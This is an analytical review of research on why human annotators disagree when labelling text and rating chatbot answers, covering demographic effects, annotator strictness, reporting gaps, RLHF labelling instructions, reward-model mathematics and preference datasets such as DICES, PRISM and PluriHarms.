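The starting value, *b*₀, is the expected rating from a reference annotator, here an Asian man aged 18 to 25 with a high school degree. Each of the other *b* terms is the difference that one of annotator *j*'s traits makes. The term *u*ᵢ is how much more or less offensive comment *i* is than the average comment, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. For an average comment, the model predicts a rating of 1.998 − 0.022 + 0.184 + 0.309 + 0.052 = 2.52 from a Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, and 1.998 − 0.104 − 0.142 = 1.75 from a White man aged 35 to 39 with a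 high school degree.

Pei and Jurgens compared annotators by trait in three of the tasks. In the table, a positive number means the first group gave higher ratings or, in the reading task, more accurate answers.

| Groups compared | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black and White annotators | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
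| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Graduate and high school degrees | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Men and women did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the comments, which surprised Pei and Jurgens because some earlier research had found a difference. Education made no significant difference either. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than every other racial group did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to how Reddit users write. The researchers had deliberately picked many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most, so the gaps would probably be smaller in a random sample of comments.

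People with a college or graduate degree rated the same emails as less polite than people with a high school degree did. Pei and Jurgens connect this with social status, since people of higher status may expect more deference. Graduates may also read more office email. The wording of the emails had a much larger effect than education. The original emails had an average politeness rating of 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6, a difference more than five times as large as the gap between education groups.

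The reading task shows that annotators' traits can correlate with labels even when a question has a right answer. Pei and Jurgens link the differences to unequal schooling and economic opportunity, though they had no data to test this. The way people highlight text also affected the scores. Annotators usually found the right answer but often lost points by marking more words than the official answer contained. In eight of the 50 imperfect results that Pei and Jurgens checked, the annotators were right and the official answer was wrong.

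The Reddit comments in POPQUORN came from Ruddit, an older dataset that already had offensiveness scores. The average rating from White annotators in POPQUORN correlated with those scores at 0.66, compared with about 0.41 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens concluded that Ruddit's annotators had probably been mostly White.

This inference overlooks how many ratings went into each average. Each comment had about nine ratings. In a sample that matches the US population, roughly six of them would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is much steadier than a single rating. If individual ratings have a reliability of 0.29, which was the alpha for this task, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

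0.29*k* / (1 + 0.29(*k* − 1))

All the ratings together correlated with the Ruddit scores at 0.67. This implies that a single rating should correlate with the scores at about 0.41, and an average of six at about 0.64, whatever the annotators' race. The published correlations are almost exactly these, so the comparison is not evidence of the race of Ruddit's annotators.

### Individual habits behind the group differences

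A more serious weakness is that the model allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Each annotator rated 50 comments. If one 62-year-old happens to be easily offended, the model treats that person's 50 high ratings almost as if 50 different people in their sixties had given them.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the offensiveness analysis with an added term for each annotator's general strictness. None of the trait effects remained significant, though the estimates hardly changed. For example, the gap between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

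Some of the groups were also tiny. Judging by the standard errors, the largest racial gap in the original analysis, about 0.59 points between Black and Hispanic annotators, rests on fewer than ten Hispanic annotators, and the finding that non-binary people rated comments as less offensive than men did rests on fewer than ten non-binary annotators.

The new analysis does not rule out an effect of race. The reproduced results compare each racial group only with Asian annotators, of whom there were probably about 20. The comparison between Black and White annotators involves more people. Based on the published figures, its standard error should be about 0.11, so a gap of 0.29 would still be statistically significant by an ordinary test. Maurer and colleagues did use White annotators as the reference group in their main analysis and found no clear effect of race, but their method is designed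 to shrink small effects towards zero.

The change in the standard errors can also be used to estimate how much annotators' personal strictness matters. Suppose that, once differences between comments are set aside, a share *r* of the remaining variation comes from lasting differences between annotators. With 50 ratings per person, the first model's standard errors for traits would then be too small by a factor of

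√(1 + 49*r*)

The actual factor was about 3.6, which makes *r* about 0.24. Combining this with the alpha of 0.29 gives a rough breakdown of all the variation in the offensiveness ratings.

| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences between comments | 29% |
| Annotators' general strictness | 17% |
| Everything else | 54% |

If the annotators' racial and age mix matched that of the US population, the four traits together would account for only about 2% of the variation, and this 2% is part of the 17% that strictness accounts for. Even 2% is probably an overestimate, because it includes chance differences between small groups.

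More than half of the variation remains after accounting for the comment itself and the annotator's general strictness. Some of it arises when a particular comment bothers one person more than another, perhaps because of something in that person's life. Some is inconsistency, which no information about an annotator's background could explain. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time.

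### Gender in four other tasks

The small difference between men and women in POPQUORN fits earlier work in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Annotators had rated the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of word pairs, the sentiment of texts containing words such as "young" and "old", and how certain a writer seemed that a statement was true.

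Biester and colleagues used permutation tests to check whether gender explained differences in annotators' ratings. They first measured how far men's and women's ratings differed. Then they randomly assigned the annotators to two groups of the same sizes and measured the difference again, repeating this up to 10,000 times. If the random groups often differed as much as the men and women had, the original difference could be due to chance rather than gender.

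Biester and colleagues plotted men's and women's ratings for every task. The ratings looked somewhat different each time, but only the sentiment ratings differed significantly, with men more often choosing the milder labels "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative". Even this result deserves some caution, because the researchers decided what to test after looking at the charts. They also checked whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and whether men agreed more with other men than with women, but neither pattern was significant in any dataset.

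These null results vary in strength. Only three men and three women rated the headlines, and six people can form two groups of three in just ten ways, so a random split would often look like the real one. The word-similarity test is more convincing because it had 353 annotators and its designers chose some of the word pairs because men and women tend to associate them differently. If gender generally affected such judgements, this dataset should have been a good place to see it.

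Biester and colleagues warn against extending their results to other tasks or traits. Differences between groups may also depend on the instructions. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic backgrounds mark arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines, and the size of the differences between groups varied widely with the guidelines. A percentage for how much of the disagreement background explains is therefore specific to the task, texts and instructions used.

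### From group averages to individual annotators

Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to how any one member will label a text. Suppose that the average offensiveness rating is 0.2 standard deviations higher in group A than in group B, and that ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If one person from each group rates a comment, the difference between their ratings has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person from group A will give the higher rating with probability

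Φ(0.2 / 1.41) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In other words, the member of the stricter group is stricter only 56% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. With two groups of equal size, knowing which group somebody belongs to explains about 1% of the variation in ratings.

The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about individuals from the average of their group. Xu and Jurgens trace the warning against it to a 1950 paper by Robinson. An annotation project commits this fallacy if, for example, it recruits one Black annotator and treats that person's labels as the view of Black readers. Agreement is low among people judging slurs aimed at their own group, so the labels can depend heavily on which person the project recruits.

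Small differences between groups of annotators can still matter when they affect millions of texts. If group B rates 10% of comments above the level at which a platform removes them, and group A's ratings are 0.2 standard deviations higher, group A will rate about 14% of comments above that level. A platform that relied on group A's labels would then remove 40% more comments than one that relied on group B's, even though nobody could tell from a single rating which group it came from. The mix of people in an annotator pool can therefore matter, even though the ecological fallacy is a reason not to guess an individual's label from their traits.

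### Predicting labels from traits or from past answers

If traits shape how people label texts, a computer model given an annotator's traits should predict that person's labels better than a model given only the text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets with 147,648 labels from 2,614 American annotators. The datasets covered offensiveness and politeness (both from POPQUORN), sentiment (the data Biester and colleagues had used), the intimacy of tweets, and the safety of chatbot conversations.

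Orlikowski and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text. One version received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an arbitrary number that identified the annotator, and a fourth received the text, the number and the traits. They trained and tested each version 30 times on each dataset to reduce the effect of chance.

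In the first test, the models predicted how annotators from the training data would rate new texts. Traits improved the predictions a little on every dataset, but the identifying number improved them much more, and adding traits to the number brought no further gain. The number has no meaning in itself, so the model could only have learned from the annotator's other ratings, which might show, for example, that annotator 42 rarely calls anything offensive.

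The second test used annotators who were absent from the training data, so the number was now useless, as expected. But the traits were nearly useless too. If the model had learned in the first test that, for example, older women tend to rate emails as more polite, it should have been able to apply that to a new annotator from that group.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why traits had helped in the first test. They separated annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data from those with a common combination, and found that the gain came mostly from the annotators with unique combinations. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model could memorise how she rated texts without learning anything about Hispanic women.

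Matthias Orlikowski had also led a 2023 study, which found that traits added nothing once a model was given each annotator's identity. His team interpreted this as a case of the ecological fallacy. The 2025 experiment used combinations of four traits, which are less crude than single traits such as gender and so might have worked better, but it still found no benefit for new annotators.

A 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues obtained different results. Including annotators' traits improved predictions, while including numbers that identified individual annotators made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models might explain the difference in results, but they did not test this.

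A larger or newer model might find patterns that Llama 3 8B missed, but there may be few to find. Hu and Collier, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variation in labels in each dataset they examined. Even at 10%, two groups of equal size would differ by 0.67 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen member of the stricter group would be stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other only 68% of the time.

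The five datasets also contained mostly general material, and the models were given only four annotator traits. These did not include whether an annotator spoke African American English, had played a particular game or belonged to the group a comment insulted. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. A model trained mostly on other texts would be unlikely to learn this pattern.

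Models given annotators' ID numbers also came closest to predicting how many people would choose each rating on texts that divided annotators. A developer who wants to represent a range of opinions may therefore gain more from keeping each annotator's labels separate than from collecting demographic details, at least when the same annotators label many texts.

### Text features, traits and attitudes

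If a trait affects ratings of only certain texts, an average over a whole dataset can hide its effect. Maurer and colleagues looked for such cases in four English datasets of comments that annotators had rated as hateful, toxic or offensive. Their analysis covered more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 people, with up to 19 facts about each annotator. It began with more than 300 measurements of each text, such as its length, grammar and number of insults.

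Their regressions estimated the effects of traits and text features separately and in combination, while allowing for general differences between comments and between annotators. Because some of the many possible effects would look important by chance, Maurer and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero, meaning that, according to the model, the effect was very unlikely to be zero or to run in the opposite direction.

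The table shows how many effects passed this test. For D3CODE, whose annotators came from several countries, Maurer and colleagues split the annotators in half and analysed each half separately. They analysed three samples of CTDP, the largest dataset, because the full dataset was too large for their software.

| Dataset | Annotator traits or attitudes alone | Text features alone | Combinations |
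|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| D3CODE (in both halves) | 1 | 0 | several |
| CTDP (in at least two samples) | 2 | 0 | 6 |

No basic trait such as age, gender or race had a consistent effect by itself in any of the datasets. In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, the wording of the comment mattered most, and comments with more hateful or negative words received higher ratings. Counting effects exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the analysis of POPQUORN included 113 text features and only a handful of traits, so text features had many more chances to show an effect. The counts also don't measure how much variation each effect explains.

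Background did matter in combination with certain words. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', so the age difference that Pei and Jurgens found may be limited to comments with such words. In at least one of the two halves of the D3CODE annotators, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women.

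How ratings vary with one trait can also depend on another. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone could miss both patterns because they would offset each other. Similarly, in the Google study of news comments, groups with nearly the same average rating disagreed sharply about particular comments.

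Some apparent effects of annotator background are probably accidents of how the data was collected. Hindu annotators appeared to react differently to comments with unusual spellings or slang, but Maurer and colleagues found that they had happened to receive more of these comments and had mostly rated them as not hateful. A language model trained on the data could learn this coincidence as if it were a real effect of religion.

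Attitudes predicted ratings more consistently than basic traits did, as in the studies of African American English. In D3CODE, the only annotator characteristic that had an effect on its own in both halves of the data was how much annotators valued protecting vulnerable people from harm. In all three CTDP samples, ratings depended on whether annotators were happy to see the comment and whether they thought a platform should remove it. But someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic, so these two answers are closer to a second rating of the same comment than to a cause of the first.

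The two halves of D3CODE's annotators rated the same comments under the same instructions and had a similar mix of traits, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. A study of one half alone could easily report an effect that would disappear with new annotators. This is a good reason to distrust any single finding about how a group labels text, including the more appealing ones about older people and women.

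### Missing information about annotators

Most datasets can't be used for analyses like these, because their creators did not record or publish enough about the annotators. Biester and colleagues requested this information for 23 papers and received 16 replies. Most of those who replied had neither collected it nor considered doing so.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, across 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major computational linguistics conferences and a journal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, extracted the details from each paper. On a test set of 41 papers, its answers matched the agreed human answers about as well as two people's answers matched each other (alphas of 0.61 and 0.59).

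Papers usually state how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items people labelled (86.0%). They mention training for only 18.7% of tasks and annotators' language proficiency for 24.0%, and they provide usable guidelines for 34.1%. Information about annotators' background has become more common but is still rare.

| Information reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
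| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education are misleadingly high because the extraction rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. Experts did 855 of the 1,064 tasks counted as reporting education, so papers gave this information for other annotators in at most 209 tasks, or about 8% of the total. The rules for age, gender and similar traits were stricter and required actual numbers, so a paper that said only that its annotators were "diverse" did not count.

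The figure for political orientation is also less certain than it looks. None of the 41 test papers reported political orientation, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues could not check whether the language model would detect it. They found their papers by searching for terms such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", and warn that papers which emphasise annotation may report more about it than others do.

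Papers on hate speech, sentiment and other subjects where background is most likely to matter were somewhat better at reporting annotators' language, but fewer than 35% stated whether annotators were native speakers, and about 20% mentioned training. Reporting was poorer when people evaluated a language model's output than when they created a dataset, although these evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

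When a paper leaves out its annotators' training or language background, readers cannot tell whether low agreement came from untrained annotators, poor knowledge of the language or a real difference of opinion. They also cannot check whether a dataset of tweets in African American English had any annotators who spoke the dialect, which even the description "native English speaker" would not show. Such an omission does not mean that the project was careless, since its annotators may have had excellent training that nobody described.

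Publishing more traits also makes annotators easier to recognise, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues advise against collecting sensitive information that a task does not need.

A cheaper and safer first step would be to publish every individual label with an anonymous annotator ID. Other researchers could then separate strict annotators from lenient ones and find texts that consistently divide people. Where knowledge of a dialect or community could change the labels, a project could also ask annotators about that knowledge directly instead of using their race or age as a proxy.

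## Preference ratings that train chatbots

Annotators who compare chatbot answers have to imagine even more than those who label finished posts. They usually see a request with two or more answers and choose the one they think is best. The best answer depends on who sent the request and why, which is rarely clear from the request.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests were. One of the requests they disagreed about most was a question about which objects academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. A plain list with references would be a good answer for a nursing student, but it could be dangerous for a teenager in distress, for whom an offer of support would be better. Annotators may also have to consider other people who could read the answer, such as members of a forum where the user posts it.

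### What OpenAI told its labellers

The best-known published instructions come from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers from its language models. Most of the requests in the ranking task came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page.

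The team asked labellers to work out what each customer wanted and to skip requests that were very unclear. Some of the paper's sample requests state their audience, such as one for a summary that a second-grade student could follow. Another consists only of the words "start with where". Labellers marked about 8% of the requests in the ranking data as ambiguous.

In its instructions for final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers to picture the user in several ways. A helpful answer should address the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". It should also allow for users in other countries, so "football" shouldn't mean American football and "the president" isn't necessarily the American one. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labellers to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. When two answers were harmful in different ways, it told them to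 consider which was more likely to hurt the people most affected in the real world.

These instructions can conflict. A healthy labeller might prefer a strict diet plan for personal use but worry about giving the same plan to someone with an eating disorder. The instructions put harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, but the labeller still has to guess how likely such a person is to be asking.

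Early in the project, OpenAI's labellers had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violence or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The customer assistant question gives labellers a shared imaginary setting, but that setting often doesn't fit the request. For example, a gruesome scene that suits a horror writer would be odd from a customer assistant. Only 8.4% of the requests in the ranking data were for chat, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as stories and advertisements.

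The priorities also changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages without any change of opinion.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may have misread what users wanted. They did not measure how often this happened, which would have required asking the users.

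### Annotators who write their own requests

A more recent project at Meta, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), removes some of this guesswork by having annotators write requests themselves. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose the best of four answers at each turn. They wrote all the messages except some of the opening requests, which the team supplied.

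An annotator who wrote the request knows who is asking and why. This is an improvement, though someone paid to think of a question may care less about the answer than someone who needs it. When the request is supplied, the annotator still has to guess who is asking and why. Annotators explained their preference in 44% of the comparisons, and the explanations sometimes hint at whom they had in mind. One annotator preferred an answer because its advice was measured and recognised that children develop at their own pace. That would reassure the anxious parent of a healthy child, but it could be poor advice for a parent whose child needs a doctor.

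### The people who do the work

Nineteen of InstructGPT's labellers answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The labellers for OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more often white and American.

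OpenAI also selected labellers for agreement with its own staff. Applicants to label data for InstructGPT ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a rough cut-off. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers, and not with human values in general.

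Newer reports on the workforce mostly cover data work of all kinds. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union survey may attract people with complaints, so these shares could be higher than in the workforce as a whole.

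Conditions in Kenya can be much worse. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that many data labellers there earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic videos. He then worked a second job as the human behind supposed AI companions, posing as a woman to men and as a man to women. Neither job involved comparing chatbot answers, so his account is evidence about the industry but doesn't show whose preferences chatbots learn.

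Meta's annotators seem to have had better conditions. The company hired them through a data labelling platform and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. All of them went through a training phase. Annotators with little training or time probably rely more on their first guess about who is asking, which would affect their ratings.

### How a reward model combines preferences

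A reward model gives each answer a score. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that an annotator will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the request and *r* is the score. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. During training, developers adjust the model to reduce the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

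loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, preferred answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

The loss is large when the model gives the rejected answer a much higher score than the preferred one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. The interface encouraged labellers to mark answers as tied if they seemed equally good. OpenAI dropped the ties before training, so the reward model learned nothing directly from cases where a labeller had no preference.

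The formula has no term for the annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators are in a group whose members prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% are in a group whose members prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The gap that fits a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives the following results.

| Annotators | Probability of preferring A | Score gap |
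|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Second group (40%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With enough comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of 0.49, which represents a mild preference for A that neither group holds. The model would learn the same gap if every annotator preferred A with probability 0.62, so the gap does not distinguish divided annotators from annotators who all mildly prefer A.

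The mix of annotators also determines which answer scores higher. Answer A does when more than three sevenths of the annotators (about 43%) come from the first group. If a company recruited only 40% from that group, the pooled rate for A would be 0.48, and B would score higher.

Developers next train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, which can exaggerate a mild preference. OpenAI subtracted a penalty, scaled by a number β, from the score when the chatbot's answers became too different from those of an earlier version. If two answers start out equally likely, a chatbot that maximizes the score minus the penalty gives A rather than B with odds of e^(score gap/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds would be 62 to 38, matching the annotators' pooled preference. OpenAI used β = 0.02, which gives e^24.5, or more than 40 billion to 1. Real training stops well short of this limit but moves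 toward it, so the 40% of people who would usually prefer B could end up almost never seeing that answer.

Stating in the request who is asking would help only if groups of annotators disagree because they imagine different people asking. The reward model could then learn one score gap between two responses for a student, for example, and a different gap for a teenager in distress.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This shows that the labellers' preferences were fairly similar, but it is much weaker evidence about the public, since OpenAI had recruited all the labellers through the same two companies and screened them with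 the same tests.

The two groups in the example could be the same people at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may change which answers annotators prefer. If annotators prefer A with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.2 when exhausted, and are exhausted 40% of the time, the pooled rate is again 0.62. Shifts in random directions would mostly average out over many comparisons. A shift that pushed most annotators the same way would remain, and high agreement among annotators would not rule it out.

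Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured strained annotators' preferences. They note that most public evidence about psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from people who compare answers. Companies would be best placed to test the idea because they can see how long each annotator has been working and on what.

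### Datasets that record who gave each rating

Several public datasets keep each person's ratings separate and include information about that person. Google's DICES contains ratings of chatbot safety. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) and Meta's Community Alignment record which answers people prefer.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173, in the US and India | 60 to 70 |
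| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123, in the US | 123 |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 1 per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603, in five countries | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. For DICES-350, they recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and white annotators across three age groups. Each annotator answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made that annotator's overall rating "unsafe". After the team removed 19 annotators for careless work, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

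The published differences between racial groups are in how much annotators of the same group agreed with each other. Latine annotators had the highest agreement by a chance-corrected measure. White annotators were the most likely to give their own group's most popular answer, and multiracial annotators were the least likely. The two measures can rank groups differently because raw agreement is high in any group that usually answers "safe".

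The Latine annotators may also have been more careful. According to the published counts, none of the 19 people removed for careless work were Latine, while every other group lost between three and six members. Even after those removals, the higher agreement among Latine annotators may partly reflect attention to the task rather than a shared idea of safety.

Aroyo and colleagues found a larger gap between the crowd and Google's own safety experts. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules the crowd did not know.

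PRISM's participants talked to 21 language models and scored the models' answers. The typical participant held six conversations. Because each prompt has only one annotator, the dataset cannot directly show whether two groups prefer different answers to the same prompt. If older people gave lower scores than younger ones, for example, they might have stricter standards or have asked questions the models answered badly.

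Community Alignment addresses this by giving some prompts to at least ten people. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and the typical annotator held 26 conversations. The annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same countries. For each of 20 everyday requests, people chose among four answers. Most sets of answers differed on one of two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For a request such as "I'm struggling with a loss", one answer might draw on the user's faith and another on the idea that healing takes time.

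The survey's main finding is that people's preferences differ widely within countries. In all five, the average choice was close to a balanced answer, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. By the team's measure, these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

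Chance probably makes people look more varied than they are. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person's score on a scale would rest on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three value-based answers would often score well away from the middle. The models' scores rest on about three times as many prompts, so they would be less spread out. The main analysis also left out every case in which a person chose the fourth answer, an ordinary Llama response, although choosing it suggests satisfaction with what models already write. Neither problem explains why the models all leaned the same way, so the survey is better evidence of the models' uniformity than of how much people differ.

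This uniformity limits what even a diverse group of annotators can express. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. A religious annotator who sees four secular answers has to choose one, and the reward model is trained on that choice as a preference. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60% by asking the model for four answers representing diverse values, and they used this method for Community Alignment.

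PluriHarms had 100 annotators each rate the same 150 requests for harm, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation, close to the rough figure for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Adding combinations of traits raised this to about 7%, but that model had 24 predictors and only 100 people. Even 24 meaningless predictors would by chance explain about a quarter of the differences between 100 people's average ratings.

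### Are the ratings preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual assumption in research on disagreement that each annotator has a preference to report. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training on a reward model described above.) The paper draws on decades of research on opinion surveys. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

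Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of rating. A *non-attitude* is a rating from someone with no preference. A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A *measurement artefact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread answer.

Four checks have been proposed to test whether ratings reflect genuine preferences. Annotators can rate the same item twice, rate two wordings of the same request, see the same answers in a different order, or rate several items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should produce similar ratings each time. None of these checks would catch annotators who consistently interpret the task in different ways. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check and still disagree, as can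 two annotators who always picture different users.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how many of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers treated a large difference as a non-attitude when they could not think of a reason to have a preference, then reported that all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were non-attitudes.

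Some of these ratings may have had reasons that the text does not show. PRISM's participants scored answers alongside other models' answers, so an ordinary greeting might get a higher score next to a faulty one than next to a friendlier one. Another participant, after thanking a model for its advice, gave the same "You're welcome" 100 the first time and 50 the second. That person may have been rating the conversation so far, and the earlier advice may have been better.

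PluriHarms compared ratings of seven pairs of similar requests and considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. For those three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

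### How many harm labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew samples of five people from each half and from everyone. Compared with samples from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) in samples from the more consistent half and for 11 in samples from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons.

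Some labels would have changed even if the team had split the annotators at random, because a majority of five is unstable when a request's ratings are close to the cut-off of 50. The paper does not report a comparison with random halves, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes were due to consistency.

The paper's other headline figure needs a similar correction. According to the abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

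The measure of inconsistency is a more serious problem because it compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. For each annotator, it divides the variance of the ratings for requests on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings. An annotator who gives every self-harm request about 90 therefore counts as consistent, while one who gives 10 to a request about prevention and 95 to a request for a method counts as inconsistent, even if that person would repeat both ratings exactly.

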